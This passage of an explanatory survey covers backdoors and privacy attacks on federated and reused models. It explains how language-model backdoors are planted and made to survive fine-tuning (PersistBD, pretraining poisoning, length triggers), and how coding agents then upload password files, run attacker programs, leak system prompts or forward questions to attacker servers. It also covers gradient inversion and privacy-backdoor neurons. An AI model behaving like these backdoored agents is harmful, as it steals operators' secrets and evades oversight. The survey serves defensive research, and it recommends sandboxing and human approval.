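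A defence that stops known attacks may fail against new ones, so some researchers look for guarantees. In *CRFL* (2021), by Xie, Chen and colleagues, the server scales down the combined model's weights whenever they exceed a set size, then adds random noise before the next round. After training, the server makes many noisy copies of the final model and takes a majority vote among them for each input. If poisoning has moved the weights only a little compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the poisoned model are hard to tell apart from those of a clean one, and the poisoning cannot change an answer that has a clear majority.

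The resulting certificate guarantees, with high probability, that the vote on a given input is the same as it would have been if the attackers had trained on clean data. It holds only while the number of attackers, the share of examples they poison, the size of the trigger and the enlargement of their updates stay within a calculated limit. The answer can still be wrong, since a cleanly trained model also makes mistakes, including mistakes caused by a trigger that would fool any model. The analysis also assumes that all the attackers act in the same round, so it does not cover gradual attacks repeated over several rounds. Xie and colleagues tested the certificate on simple classifiers for loan records, handwritten digits and letters. A trigger that covers the main subject of a picture, as in FB-FTL, is a much larger change than such a certificate is likely to allow.

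### Language models with shared adapters

Participants who fine-tune a language model together usually exchange adapters, because the full model is too large to send back and forth. Adapters change the computation inside the frozen base model, so attackers face fewer restrictions than in FB-FTL, and an ordinary trigger word is enough to activate the backdoor.

A backdoor can enter a federated model even when no participant is malicious. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026), ten honest participants fine-tuned models with seven billion parameters, and some of them had unknowingly collected poisoned examples from public sources. With the poisoning rate held at 10%, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time when one participant had poisoned data and more than 60% of the time when four did. When the poisoned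 examples were spread evenly over all ten, the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time with only 2% of the examples poisoned. Two defences, Krum and FreqFed (a filter that analyses the frequencies in an update), kept the success rate near zero as long as most participants had clean data. They failed once most participants had poisoned data, because poisoned updates were then the majority.

In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result for FreqFed, with up to four deliberate attackers among ten participants. In a test where the trigger was meant to produce negative opinions, FreqFed caught 23% of the malicious updates and wrongly rejected 52% of the honest ones. FLAME caught 19%, based on the results for individual attacks (the paper's own average is 16%), and wrongly rejected half of the honest updates. Participants here had more varied data than in Zhao and colleagues'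 main experiments, which may explain the difference. Honest updates were scattered, while the attackers shared a goal and sent updates that closely resembled each other, so a filter that accepts the most tightly grouped updates will accept the malicious ones.

FedGraph, the defence Chen and colleagues propose, looks for this excessive agreement, and caught 95.5% of the malicious updates in the same test. It works on a similar idea to FoolsGold, and a lone attacker could also evade it by having nobody to agree with. The detection rates may not hold for usable models, because the models in the study predicted text badly. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 353 with FedGraph and over 100,000 with the other methods, while a working model of this size would normally score in the single or low double digits. Heavy random noise stopped every attack but reduced the model's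 output to gibberish.

One attacker can have more influence when there is no central server. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) connected 16 participants so that each exchanged adapters with three neighbours and averaged them with its own. The attacker's adapter therefore made up a quarter of each neighbour's average, instead of the sixteenth it would make up if a server averaged all 16. The backdoor made a model refuse any request containing a trigger word. It worked on 48% to 63% of such requests in the attacker's immediate neighbours, depending on the model and data, and on up to 78% in the worst-affected honest participant. The neighbours passed the backdoor on even though they had never trained on a poisoned example. In the runs that the researchers tracked round by round, the backdoor had almost no visible effect for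 roughly the first ten of the 24 rounds.

Their defence, CHORUS, tests what an adapter does instead of comparing its numbers with others. Each recipient shows the adapter an example of a refusal and measures how readily it copies the refusal, which backdoored adapters do more often, and the recipients then vote. In a second test, they look for refusal sentences that the adapter seems to have memorised. CHORUS reduced the attack's success rate among the attacker's neighbours to at most 2.2% and rejected no more than 4.7% of honest adapters. However, it made training three to four times slower, and it needs an honest majority among every participant's neighbours. Both tests are designed for backdoors that cause refusals, so detecting one that inserts a false fact or a flaw in code would require different tests.

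### Hiding updates from the server

All of these filters require access to individual updates, but participants have good reason to conceal them, because updates can reveal the training records. A dishonest server can also use what it recovers to plant a backdoor. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), the server did this with training text reconstructed from 20% of the participants' updates.

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing else. Take the three hospitals from earlier, whose honest updates to one weight were +0.02 and +0.04, while the third sent −0.30. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 5 for the first and second hospitals, −2 for the first and third, and 7 for the second and third, the server receives

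- 0.02 + 5 − 2 = 3.02
- 0.04 − 5 + 7 = 2.04
- −0.30 + 2 − 7 = −5.30

The random numbers cancel in the sum, which is −0.24, and the server correctly lowers the weight by 0.08. But it cannot read the individual updates, so it cannot detect that one hospital sent −0.30, take a median, shrink an oversized update or query the third hospital about its update. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add numbers it cannot read, creates the same problem and, as Hallaji and colleagues point out, requires a lot of computation.

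Some checks still work when individual updates are hidden. CRFL needs only the combined model, because it limits the size of that model's parameters and adds noise to them. *RoFL* (2023), by Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, has each participant attach a cryptographic proof that the size of its hidden update is below the cap. This rules out model replacement but not a small update in a harmful direction. Closer inspection requires participants to give up some privacy, or to trust a third party or protected hardware to carry it out.

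### What open training runs check

Some projects train language models over the internet with unvetted contributors. The projects can inspect everything because the training data are public. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run at the time, in which at least 70 contributors helped train a 72-billion-parameter model. In a typical round, about 24 contributors submitted updates, and the system used updates from about 17.

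A program called a validator decides which updates to use. It checks that a contributor is online and working from the current model. For a sample of contributors, it also measures how well the model predicts a small batch of text before and after applying the update. If an update helps more with random text than with the text assigned to that contributor, the contributor gets a negative score, which discourages people from copying each other's work. Finally, the system scales updates relative to their median size, so that nobody can take over the model with one very large update. This is a cap like c, but it depends on the other contributors' updates.

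These checks are good at catching laziness, copying and sabotage that makes the model worse, but they are much less suited to catching a backdoor. The text the validator uses to measure improvement is unlikely to contain the trigger, so a contributor who did its assigned work and added a small change toward the backdoor each round could still score well.

*Agora* (2026) does some of the checking before contributors can join. A component called the Authorizer verifies that they are running an unmodified copy of the training software. This makes it harder to tamper with updates directly, but the unmodified software would still train on poisoned text if contributors could supply their own.

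When contributors hold different layers of one model, as in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment, no contributor submits a complete update to score. An earlier method had a second worker repeat each worker's calculations, so in a network of 320 workers, 160 only checked the other 160. *SENTINEL* (2026) avoids this duplication by checking the signals passed between layers.

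## Coding agents built on a backdoored language model

A reuser who suspects a backdoor may hope to remove it by training the model on enough clean data. In the image classifiers described earlier, whether this worked depended on how the attacker had planted the backdoor and which layers the reuser retrained. It seems more likely to work in language models, because reusers often retrain every weight on thousands of examples.

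Backdoors are especially dangerous in coding agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them read files, edit code and run commands, often with little supervision. Besides giving wrong answers, as a backdoored image classifier would, a backdoored agent can send a company's passwords to an attacker.

Language-model backdoors can outlast later training. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), Shen, Ji and colleagues trained BERT and similar models to produce one fixed list of numbers for any text containing the trigger, so the backdoor carried over to whatever classifier a reuser added. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code kept it through reinforcement learning meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless.

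### From backdoored model to finished agent

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) acted as both supplier and reuser. As the supplier, they planted the same backdoor in three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a short code comment. When it appeared in the task description or in something the agent read while working, the agent was supposed to upload the project's file of passwords and access keys to the attacker's server. An attacker could put such a comment in a public code repository and wait for an agent to read it.

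Acting as the reuser, they trained each model in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned over 3,000 updates to imitate 5,000 transcripts of agents that had solved programming tasks. Reinforcement learning lasted 150 steps, each using a small batch of tasks from a pool of 1,600. The model tried every task in the batch four times, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt that solved the task earned full marks, and a failed repair earned partial marks if it resembled the correct one. The fine-tuning tasks did not overlap with those used to plant the backdoor.

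To measure what was left of the backdoor, Zhan and colleagues inserted the comment into 100 unfinished transcripts and checked whether the agent's next step was the upload. In the main test they inserted it at a random point, and in a second test at the first possible point, when the agent had done almost nothing. Before the reuser's training, the success rate in the main test was 100% for all three models. The table shows the rates after that training, including those for backdoors that the attacker had refined before release with PersistBD, a method explained below.

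| Model | Backdoor | Random point, after fine-tuning | Random point, after reinforcement learning | First place, after fine-tuning | First place, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Ordinary | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 3B | Refined | 21% | 22% | 1% | 1% |
| 7B | Ordinary | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 7B | Refined | 74% | 76% | 34% | 42% |
| 30B | Ordinary | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
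| 30B | Refined | 37% | 36% | 34% | 33% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. Each percentage point is a single transcript, so most of the changes in the second stage are noise. Even the rise from 6% to 12% could be chance, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether such increases would happen again. The second stage also had little opportunity to change the model, because it ran for a twentieth as many steps as the fine-tuning and its learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, was a hundred times lower. Longer reinforcement learning or a higher learning rate might have had a different effect.

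More fine-tuning lowered the rate substantially only when the examples were new. After another 3,100 updates on the same transcripts, the rate for the ordinary 7B backdoor fell from 20% to 17%. The researchers then switched to 4,871 transcripts the model had never seen, and 3,100 updates on those brought the rate down to 2%. However, the new transcripts recorded failed attempts at the tasks, and nobody checked whether the agent still worked as well afterwards.

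How much of the backdoor survives also depends on the data. In an earlier version of the experiment, which separated the attacker's tasks from the reuser's less strictly, the ordinary backdoor still succeeded 40% of the time in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model after fine-tuning. The attacker's planting data and the reuser's data shared only two complete transcripts, though they may have shared more of the underlying tasks. The 7% to 20% in the main experiment is therefore not a reliable estimate for other projects.

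None of these agents worked well. Before the researchers planted the backdoor, the 30B model solved 101 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a test based on real software bugs. Afterwards it solved 20, and the finished agent solved 14. A reuser who compared the download with the original model would have noticed the drop. The smaller models solved none of the tasks to begin with and at most 27 at the end.

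An attacker can repair this kind of damage before release. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) also found that planting a backdoor made coding agents perform worse. Acting as the attacker, they then ran a short round of reinforcement learning, which restored most or all of the lost ability and left the backdoor in place. Success rates reached 96.2%, and some of the resulting models did better on standard tests than the clean originals. Good performance is therefore no evidence that a model is clean, though poor performance may reveal a backdoor if the attacker skips this repair.

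### Strength and direction

Zhan and colleagues link a backdoor's survival to how strong it is in the released model and whether clean training pushes that model's weights in a direction that conflicts with the backdoor.

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures the model's error. The clean loss is low when the model predicts the reuser's transcripts well. The backdoor loss is low when the model gives the attacker's command a high probability after the trigger. The reuser trains the model only to lower the clean loss, but both losses depend on the same weights, so each training step also changes the backdoor loss a little.

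The gradient of a loss is the direction in which the weights would have to move for the loss to rise fastest. Write G_clean and G_back for the two gradients. A training step of size η moves the weights by −η · G_clean, and for a small step

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η · (G_back · G_clean)

The old backdoor loss represents the initial strength. The product in brackets determines what clean training does to it. Dividing this product by the length of G_back gives what Zhan and colleagues call gradient compatibility:

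C = (G_back · G_clean) / ‖G_back‖

Suppose a model has only two weights and a backdoor loss of 0.10, which means that the trigger produces the attacker's command about 90% of the time. Let G_back be (3, 4), so that lowering either weight strengthens the backdoor, and let η be 0.001.

- If G_clean is (2, −4), the product is 3 × 2 + 4 × (−4) = −10, and C is −2. Clean training lowers the first weight, which helps the backdoor, but raises the second, which hurts it more. The backdoor loss rises to 0.11.
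- If G_clean is (4, −3), the product is 0. The two effects cancel and the backdoor stays as it was.
- If G_clean is (2, 1), the product is 10, and C is 2. Clean training lowers both weights and the backdoor loss falls to 0.09. The reuser has strengthened the backdoor without ever using the trigger.

To test the idea, the researchers made many variants of one backdoored model and fine-tuned them all the same way. Among variants with compatibility near zero, the weakest backdoors kept a success rate of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, those with higher compatibility generally kept a higher success rate, with some exceptions.

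### Backdoors refined to last

PersistBD uses both properties. Before releasing the model, the attacker trains it for one more round. This strengthens the backdoor and makes its compatibility with clean training positive, and is meant to preserve the model's normal behaviour. The attacker needs some examples of the kind of work the reuser will train the model to do, but not the reuser's own data.

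In all three models, compatibility was negative before this refinement and positive after it. In the 7B model, it rose from −0.079 to +0.016, and the backdoor loss fell to roughly a thirtieth. After the reuser's fine-tuning, the refined backdoor succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary one. The finished agents solved the same number of programming tasks.

Both properties are needed. When the researchers left out the part of the training that strengthens the backdoor, only 5% survived fine-tuning. When they left out the part that raises compatibility, the released model tried to upload the passwords on 99% of inputs without the trigger, and fine-tuning erased the backdoor completely. Even with the full method, the released 7B model attempted the upload on 5% of inputs without the trigger. A reuser might have caught this by running the model on a few dozen tasks in isolation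 and logging every command. After the reuser's training, the model no longer attempted the upload without the trigger.

Strength and compatibility don't fully predict how well a backdoor survives fine-tuning. The formula covers one small training step, and the gradients change over 3,000 steps. Fine-tuning weakened the refined 7B backdoor, although its positive compatibility predicted that clean training would strengthen it. The refined 30B backdoor scored higher than the 7B one on both measures but survived half as well.

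PersistBD changes the model and keeps the trigger fixed, while an earlier method, P-Trojan, searches for a trigger whose gradients align with those of clean training. In the version of the experiment with less strictly separated data, the success rate after fine-tuning was 52% with P-Trojan alone, 80% with PersistBD alone and 100% with both.

### Hidden behaviour that earns a reward

In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, uploading the passwords did not raise the agent's score. The reinforcement-learning tasks also gave the agent no reason to try the upload, so the scoring probably had no uploads to discourage. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reported a similar result with agents for customer service and websites. According to Zhan and colleagues' summary, reinforcement learning made those agents better at their tasks but left the backdoor's success rate essentially unchanged.

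The outcome is very different when the hidden behaviour improves the score. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 a hidden tendency to forward the user's question to an attacker's server, which returned correct answers. The tendency was so weak that the models did this at most 0.2% of the time.

Suppose a model tries a hard question four times. It works alone three times and scores 0 each time, then asks the server once and scores 1. The average is 0.25, so training makes the attempt that used the server more likely and the other three less likely. Qwen3-8B never called the server during the first 144 steps of training, but by step 300 it was calling it for nearly every training question. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached about 98%. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the rates were about 20% for Qwen and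 13% for Claude. The attacker would have received every question that the models forwarded.

The reuser's data, scoring and training program were all clean. But the models had internet access during training, and the server held the answer to every training and test question because the questions came from public collections. A more weakly planted tendency did not grow. Lai and colleagues also expect no growth in behaviour unrelated to the reward, which fits the nearly flat rates in the password experiment.

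The server's answers can also have a lasting effect on the model. When Lai and colleagues added an instruction to copy a product recommendation, Qwen began to name the promoted brand of 3D printer in 68% of its answers to new questions about printers, up from 7%, even when it did not contact the server. Claude refused to copy the advertisement. Reusers who tested either model only before reinforcement learning would have found almost nothing, so they have to repeat the tests on the finished agent.

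### Poison that an honest supplier passes on

A supplier can also pass on a backdoor without knowing it. Language models first learn from huge amounts of web text, in a stage called pretraining, and anyone can publish on the web. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), of which 0.1% came from poisoned documents. They then turned each model into an agent that writes terminal commands through three stages of training without poisoned data. These were fine-tuning, preference training, in which the model learns to favour the safer of two answers, and reinforcement learning.

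The backdoor makes the agent download a program from the attacker's website and run it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, even long after training has ended. Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which would occur naturally on Anthropic's computers.

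The researchers gave each model about 1,000 requests containing its trigger and ran each request 32 times. The middle columns show how often at least one of the 32 tries produced the attacker's command, and the last column gives the rate for single tries. All figures are averages over three training runs.

| Trigger | Model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Single try, finished agent |
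|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in path | 0.6B | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Company name in path | 1.7B | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Company name in path | 4B | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4B | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The paper's headline figure of about 92% comes from the largest model, with the company-name trigger and 32 tries. The single-try figure of 50.9% is more comparable to Zhan and colleagues' results, which also come from one try per test case.

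Fine-tuning made the backdoor more effective, the opposite of its effect in the password experiment. On the 4B model, the company-name trigger worked in 3.8% of single tries straight after pretraining and in 48.7% after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that before fine-tuning, the model had not learned the format in which an agent receives and answers requests. It had already linked the trigger to the command, and clean training taught it how to act on that link.

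Some of the gap between the two triggers may come from differences in the test requests. The company-name requests were for help setting up software, where downloading and running a program is a plausible step. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks such as searching files, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloads or installation. The checks for false alarms used general terminal tasks, on which the finished agents almost never produced the command. These checks did not include setup requests with a different company's name in the path, so it is unclear how much the backdoor depends on the name rather than the type of request.

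The form of the poison also made a large difference. The results in the table come from documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, for example in a technical note. When the poison consisted of sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command, the finished 4B agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries for only 3.2% of company-name requests and almost none of the rare-string ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean conversations easily overwrites a habit learned from other conversations but does not correct a stated fact.

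Larger models were more vulnerable, which is worrying because commercial models are far larger than 4B. But individual runs varied a lot, with the three finished agents built on the 1.7B model with the company-name trigger ranging from 24.4% to 83.5%. Larger size also didn't always increase backdoor survival. In the password experiment, the 7B model retained more of its backdoor than either the 3B or the 30B model.

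Smaller amounts of poison were much less effective. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, one 4B model responded to the rare string in only 0.07% of single tries, and at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests. With 250 documents, the attack failed in every model tested. With the full 0.1% of the text poisoned, the 4B models scored 58.5% on general knowledge and reasoning tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, so these scores would have given the supplier no reason to suspect a backdoor.

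### A trigger that is only a length

Even a name in a file path is text that somebody could search for. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger instead. A language model tracks each token's position, so it can learn to behave differently once a text passes a certain length. One of the paper's models revealed its system prompt, the operator's private instructions, when the input reached about 64 tokens.

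Such a backdoor can activate without an attacker present. In another test, the researchers trained a model to email the conversation to an attacker once it grew long enough. The model produced a correct email command in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and 75% of those with 700 or more.

Wen and colleagues tested whether unrelated training would remove the backdoor. They planted the system-prompt version using programming examples, then fine-tuned the model to sort news stories by topic. The backdoor's success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of the stories correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so a reuser who tested it on that task would have seen nothing wrong.

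A reuser's clean data may contain a length trigger by accident, a weakness that rare-word triggers don't have. Each long example with a correct answer trains the model against the backdoor. Wen and colleagues measured this effect by adding such examples to the attacker's training data. A backdoor triggered by one exact length worked 97% of the time with 20 of these examples and 78% of the time with 100. A backdoor triggered by any length above a minimum still worked 95% of the time with 100.

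### How much fine-tuning cleans

Clean fine-tuning can work well against a backdoor that the attacker made no effort to protect. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), which introduced P-Trojan, found that it reduced the success rate of simple triggers to 0% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and to below 5% in one with 1 billion. In the larger coding models, the success rate after fine-tuning was still 7% to 20%, so fine-tuning is a useful but unreliable cleaning step. It is a poor defence against backdoors that were designed to persist or learned as facts during pretraining. Reinforcement learning, in the amounts tested so far, should not count as a cleaning step.

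A reuser can also train a model to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted a second backdoor, with a trigger they knew, on top of the unknown one. They then trained the model to ignore the known trigger, hoping this would also remove the unknown backdoor. Across 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other experiments, the old trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action. After the model was trained to ignore the known trigger, the original backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

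That is better than ordinary fine-tuning, but a rate "below 5%" is not zero, and the attackers in these experiments had not designed their backdoors to last. The first step was also less effective when an attacker planted several backdoors at once, erasing only about 36% of them.

A backdoor that still works a few percent of the time would hardly matter in an image classifier that makes more mistakes than that anyway. In an agent that can run commands, one success may be enough, because the attacker's server then has the passwords and further training cannot undo the leak. If each encounter with the trigger has a 7% chance of causing the upload, the chance of at least one upload in ten independent encounters is 52%. With a 2% chance per encounter, it is 64% over fifty encounters.

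Real encounters with the trigger are not fully independent. If every try with the rare string on Hu and colleagues' 4B model had had the same 1.8% chance of producing the command, about 44% of requests would have produced it at least once in 32 tries. The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated in certain requests. An attacker would therefore gain more by placing the trigger in many different projects than by repeating it in one.

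A reuser would struggle to measure rates this low. A backdoor that works 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing every time in 100 triggered tests, and the reuser doesn't know the trigger. Hu and colleagues recommend running the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions, checking commands before they run and requiring a person to approve the risky ones. These controls can stop an upload or a download whatever the trigger was.

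## Private training data recovered from shared models

A reused model can leak private data even if nobody has trained it to upload files. Training leaves traces of individual records in the weights, and anyone who obtains the model or can query it may be able to recover them. The records may belong to earlier participants, such as the supplier who trained the base model or the hospitals that contributed to a federated one. They may also belong to the reuser, who fine-tunes the base model on its own customers' letters or patients' scans. The reuser's data are at greater risk because a dishonest supplier can prepare the base model in advance to collect them.

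### Detecting a record and extracting it

Membership inference works only on a record the attacker already has. In extraction, the attacker has no copy of the record and tries to make the model reproduce it.

The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, is one of the strongest membership attacks. The attacker trains many reference models similar to the target, some with a given record and some without, and measures each model's loss on that record. Suppose the loss averages 2.0 in the models trained on the record and 2.4 in the others. If the target's loss is 2.1, the record was probably in its training data.

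Researchers often summarise such an attack by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random training record higher than a random outside record. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Researchers also report the detection rate, the share of training records the attack identifies while wrongly flagging a fixed share of outside records. If that fixed share is 1%, guessing would detect 1% of training records.

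Reference models take a lot of compute to train, so for years researchers tested large language models only with weaker attacks. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. To imitate real training runs, they trained each model for one pass over the amount of text recommended for its size, about 20 tokens per parameter. Under these conditions, LiRA's AUC never reached 0.7 and was 0.553 for the largest model. Some earlier papers had reported about 0.8, but they compared texts from before and after the model's cutoff date, so the attack may just have recognised newer writing.

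Training on the same texts repeatedly makes them easier to detect. Over ten passes, the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters rose from 0.573 to 0.797. Using a smaller dataset can have a similar effect. After a single pass through about 1 million texts, instead of the recommended 7 million, the AUC for a model of the same size was 0.753.

Hayes and colleagues also tested whether texts identified by a membership attack could be extracted from the model. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were in the training set. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50. Even for the easiest training text, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The test covered one small model trained for one pass over its data, so it does not rule out extraction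 from larger models. It does show that a successful membership attack is poor evidence that a model can reproduce the text.

Fine-tuning data are probably easier to detect than pretraining data. People who reuse a model often make several passes over a small dataset, and Hayes and colleagues found that texts seen late in training tend to be more exposed. However, results for one kind of training do not always hold for another. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that the LiRA attack behaved differently on an image network trained from scratch than on the same network with only its last layer fine-tuned.

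### The supplier's records in the reuser's model

A supplier may keep its base model private and let customers publish only the models derived from it. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether this keeps the supplier's training records private. The attacker can query the derived model and see its confidence in every class, but has no access to the base model.

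The usual attack uses the model's confidence in a record's correct label, which the adapted model may no longer have. But the record can still affect the model's confidence in the new labels. In one example, base models that had trained on a picture of a dugong, a sea mammal, became more confident after adaptation that the picture showed an elephant or a platypus, while their confidence in "scissors" hardly changed. Abascal and colleagues therefore used all the confidence scores. They trained 129 base models on random halves of a dataset and adapted each one to the new task. They then treated one as the target and used the other 128 to learn how the scores differ when a given record was in the base model's training data.

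| Base model's data → new task | Part retrained | AUC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet → Caltech 101 objects | last layer | 0.91 | 41.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet → Caltech 101 objects | 96% of weights | not given | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | last layer | 0.68 | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 90% of weights | not given | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-100 → pet breeds | everything | 0.55 | 2.6% |
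| Wikipedia → encyclopedia topics | last third | 0.67 | 8.8% |
| Wikipedia → Yahoo question topics | last third | 0.59 | 4.2% |

Run directly on the base models, LiRA detected 60.1% of the Tiny ImageNet records and 22.9% of the CIFAR-100 records at the same false-alarm rate. Adaptation therefore hid many records, but far from all. The attack on adapted models did worse when the reuser retrained more of the network or chose a less similar task, and it was little better than guessing when the new task was classifying pet breeds.

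The attacker in these tests knew a lot, including the network's design, the training method and the kinds of data used in both stages. The image models were also trained for 100 or 200 passes through their data. Hayes and colleagues' findings on repetition suggest that a supplier that trained for many passes on a small medical archive has more reason to worry about leaks than one that trained on web data for a single pass.

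### What federated updates reveal

In federated learning, the server has better evidence about the training data than someone who has only the finished model, because it receives each participant's update. As the *BadNets* example showed, training changes a weight in proportion to the number it multiplies. An update is therefore a mixture of the participant's inputs, and trying to separate them is called gradient inversion.

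In the early attacks, the server guessed a record, calculated the update it would have produced, and adjusted the guess until that update matched the one it had received. This works well for images because pixels can be changed gradually. Text is harder to recover because there is nothing halfway between two words, and many researchers considered it fairly safe. Feng, Chegne and Ma (2025) disputed that view in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, with an attack that recovered up to 92.9% of the private training text.

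An older attack, DAGER, can reconstruct whole batches of text exactly, as *SOMP* (2026) notes. Suppose participants share LoRA adapters of rank 16, and one of them trains on a text of ten tokens. The model represents each token as a vector of, say, 768 numbers. The update to an adapter matrix contains 16 mixtures of these ten vectors, which is enough to identify the ten-dimensional space that contains them. The server tries every token in the vocabulary at every position and keeps those whose vectors fall inside that space. With 200 tokens, 16 mixtures are too few and the method fails. The search is also slow, according to *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026).

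LoRA ranks usually lie between 1 and 64, so this limit seemed to protect participants who shared only adapters. But the protection depends on a base model that has not been tampered with, and in federated transfer learning the server often supplies that model. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gets around the limit by having the server alter the base model and the starting adapters. Each column of an adapter matrix then receives a mixture of token vectors dominated by the one at a chosen position, which makes the column nearly a copy of that vector.

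Each layer of the network can reveal as many tokens as the adapter's rank, and the attack uses every layer except the last. A 12-layer model such as BERT with rank-16 adapters could therefore reveal up to 176 tokens. The method also works on image patches. Sami and colleagues accept that the altered model may train badly, but they argue that participants may not notice, since phones often train overnight when nobody is watching the loss.

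*Hear No Evil* (2025), by contrast, concludes that malicious servers are not a serious threat to practical systems if its detector runs statistical checks on the model's parameters before local training begins. These checks might well detect MineGrad, which needs large, regular values in the base model's position vectors. But MineGrad appeared a year later, and an attacker who knows the checks can try to evade them. The checks also don't protect against a server that leaves the model unchanged and only studies the updates. *TIGER* (2026) warns that past failures of that kind of attack may understate the risk, since some methods failed because of small numerical disturbances, not because the updates contained too little information.

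### A neuron that stores one training example

A supplier on a model hub sees at most the reuser's finished model, which combines thousands of training updates, and never the individual updates. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) nevertheless recovered whole training examples from such models by using a privacy backdoor, a change to a base model that makes it leak the data on which someone later fine-tunes it. Their backdoor consists of neurons that each copy one example into their own weights and then stop changing.

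Take a neuron with weights w and bias b:

h = max(0, w · x + b)

If w · x + b is positive, the neuron is active. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h, which measures how much the loss would rise if the neuron's output rose. The gradient for the weights is then g · x, and the gradient for the bias is just g. With learning rate η, one training step makes these changes:

change in w = −η · g · x

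change in b = −η · g

Dividing the changes in the weights by the change in the bias gives the input x. For example, let x = (0.2, 0.7), with gradient g = 3 and learning rate η = 0.1. The weights change by (−0.06, −0.21) and the bias changes by −0.3. Dividing −0.06 and −0.21 by −0.3 recovers the input, (0.2, 0.7). The attacker doesn't need to know g or η. It set the original weights and bias, so it can find the changes by subtracting the original values from the final ones.

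The division doesn't recover either input if two inputs activate the neuron. Suppose a second input, (0.8, 0.1), arrives with a gradient of 1. The combined changes are proportional to (1.4, 2.2) for the weights and 4 for the bias, and dividing gives (0.35, 0.55), a blend of both inputs. A neuron that stayed active throughout fine-tuning would blend hundreds of inputs, so it must switch off after capturing the first one.

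The same training step can do this. If the neuron has captured an input x̂, its value for any later input x, before the cut-off at zero, is

(w · x + b) − η · g · (x̂ · x + 1)

The attacker arranges for all inputs to lie between 0 and 1, so x̂ · x cannot be negative and the last bracket is at least 1. If g is positive and large enough, the expression is negative for every later input. Suppose the neuron in the example would originally have given 0.2 for a new input (0.5, 0.5). After the capture it gives 0.2 − 0.3 × (0.45 + 1) = −0.235, so its output is zero. An inactive neuron has no gradient, so its weights keep the captured input until training ends. Feng and Tramèr compare the neuron to a latch, the circuit that holds a bit in computer memory.

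To make g large, the attacker connects the neuron to the model's output through a very large weight. When the neuron fires, its signal outweighs everything else the model has computed and pushes the answer towards whichever class has the strongest connection to it. The reuser sets those last connections at random, so with C classes the answer is wrong with probability 1 − 1/C. When the answer is wrong, training pushes the neuron's output down hard, which gives the large positive g the attacker needs.

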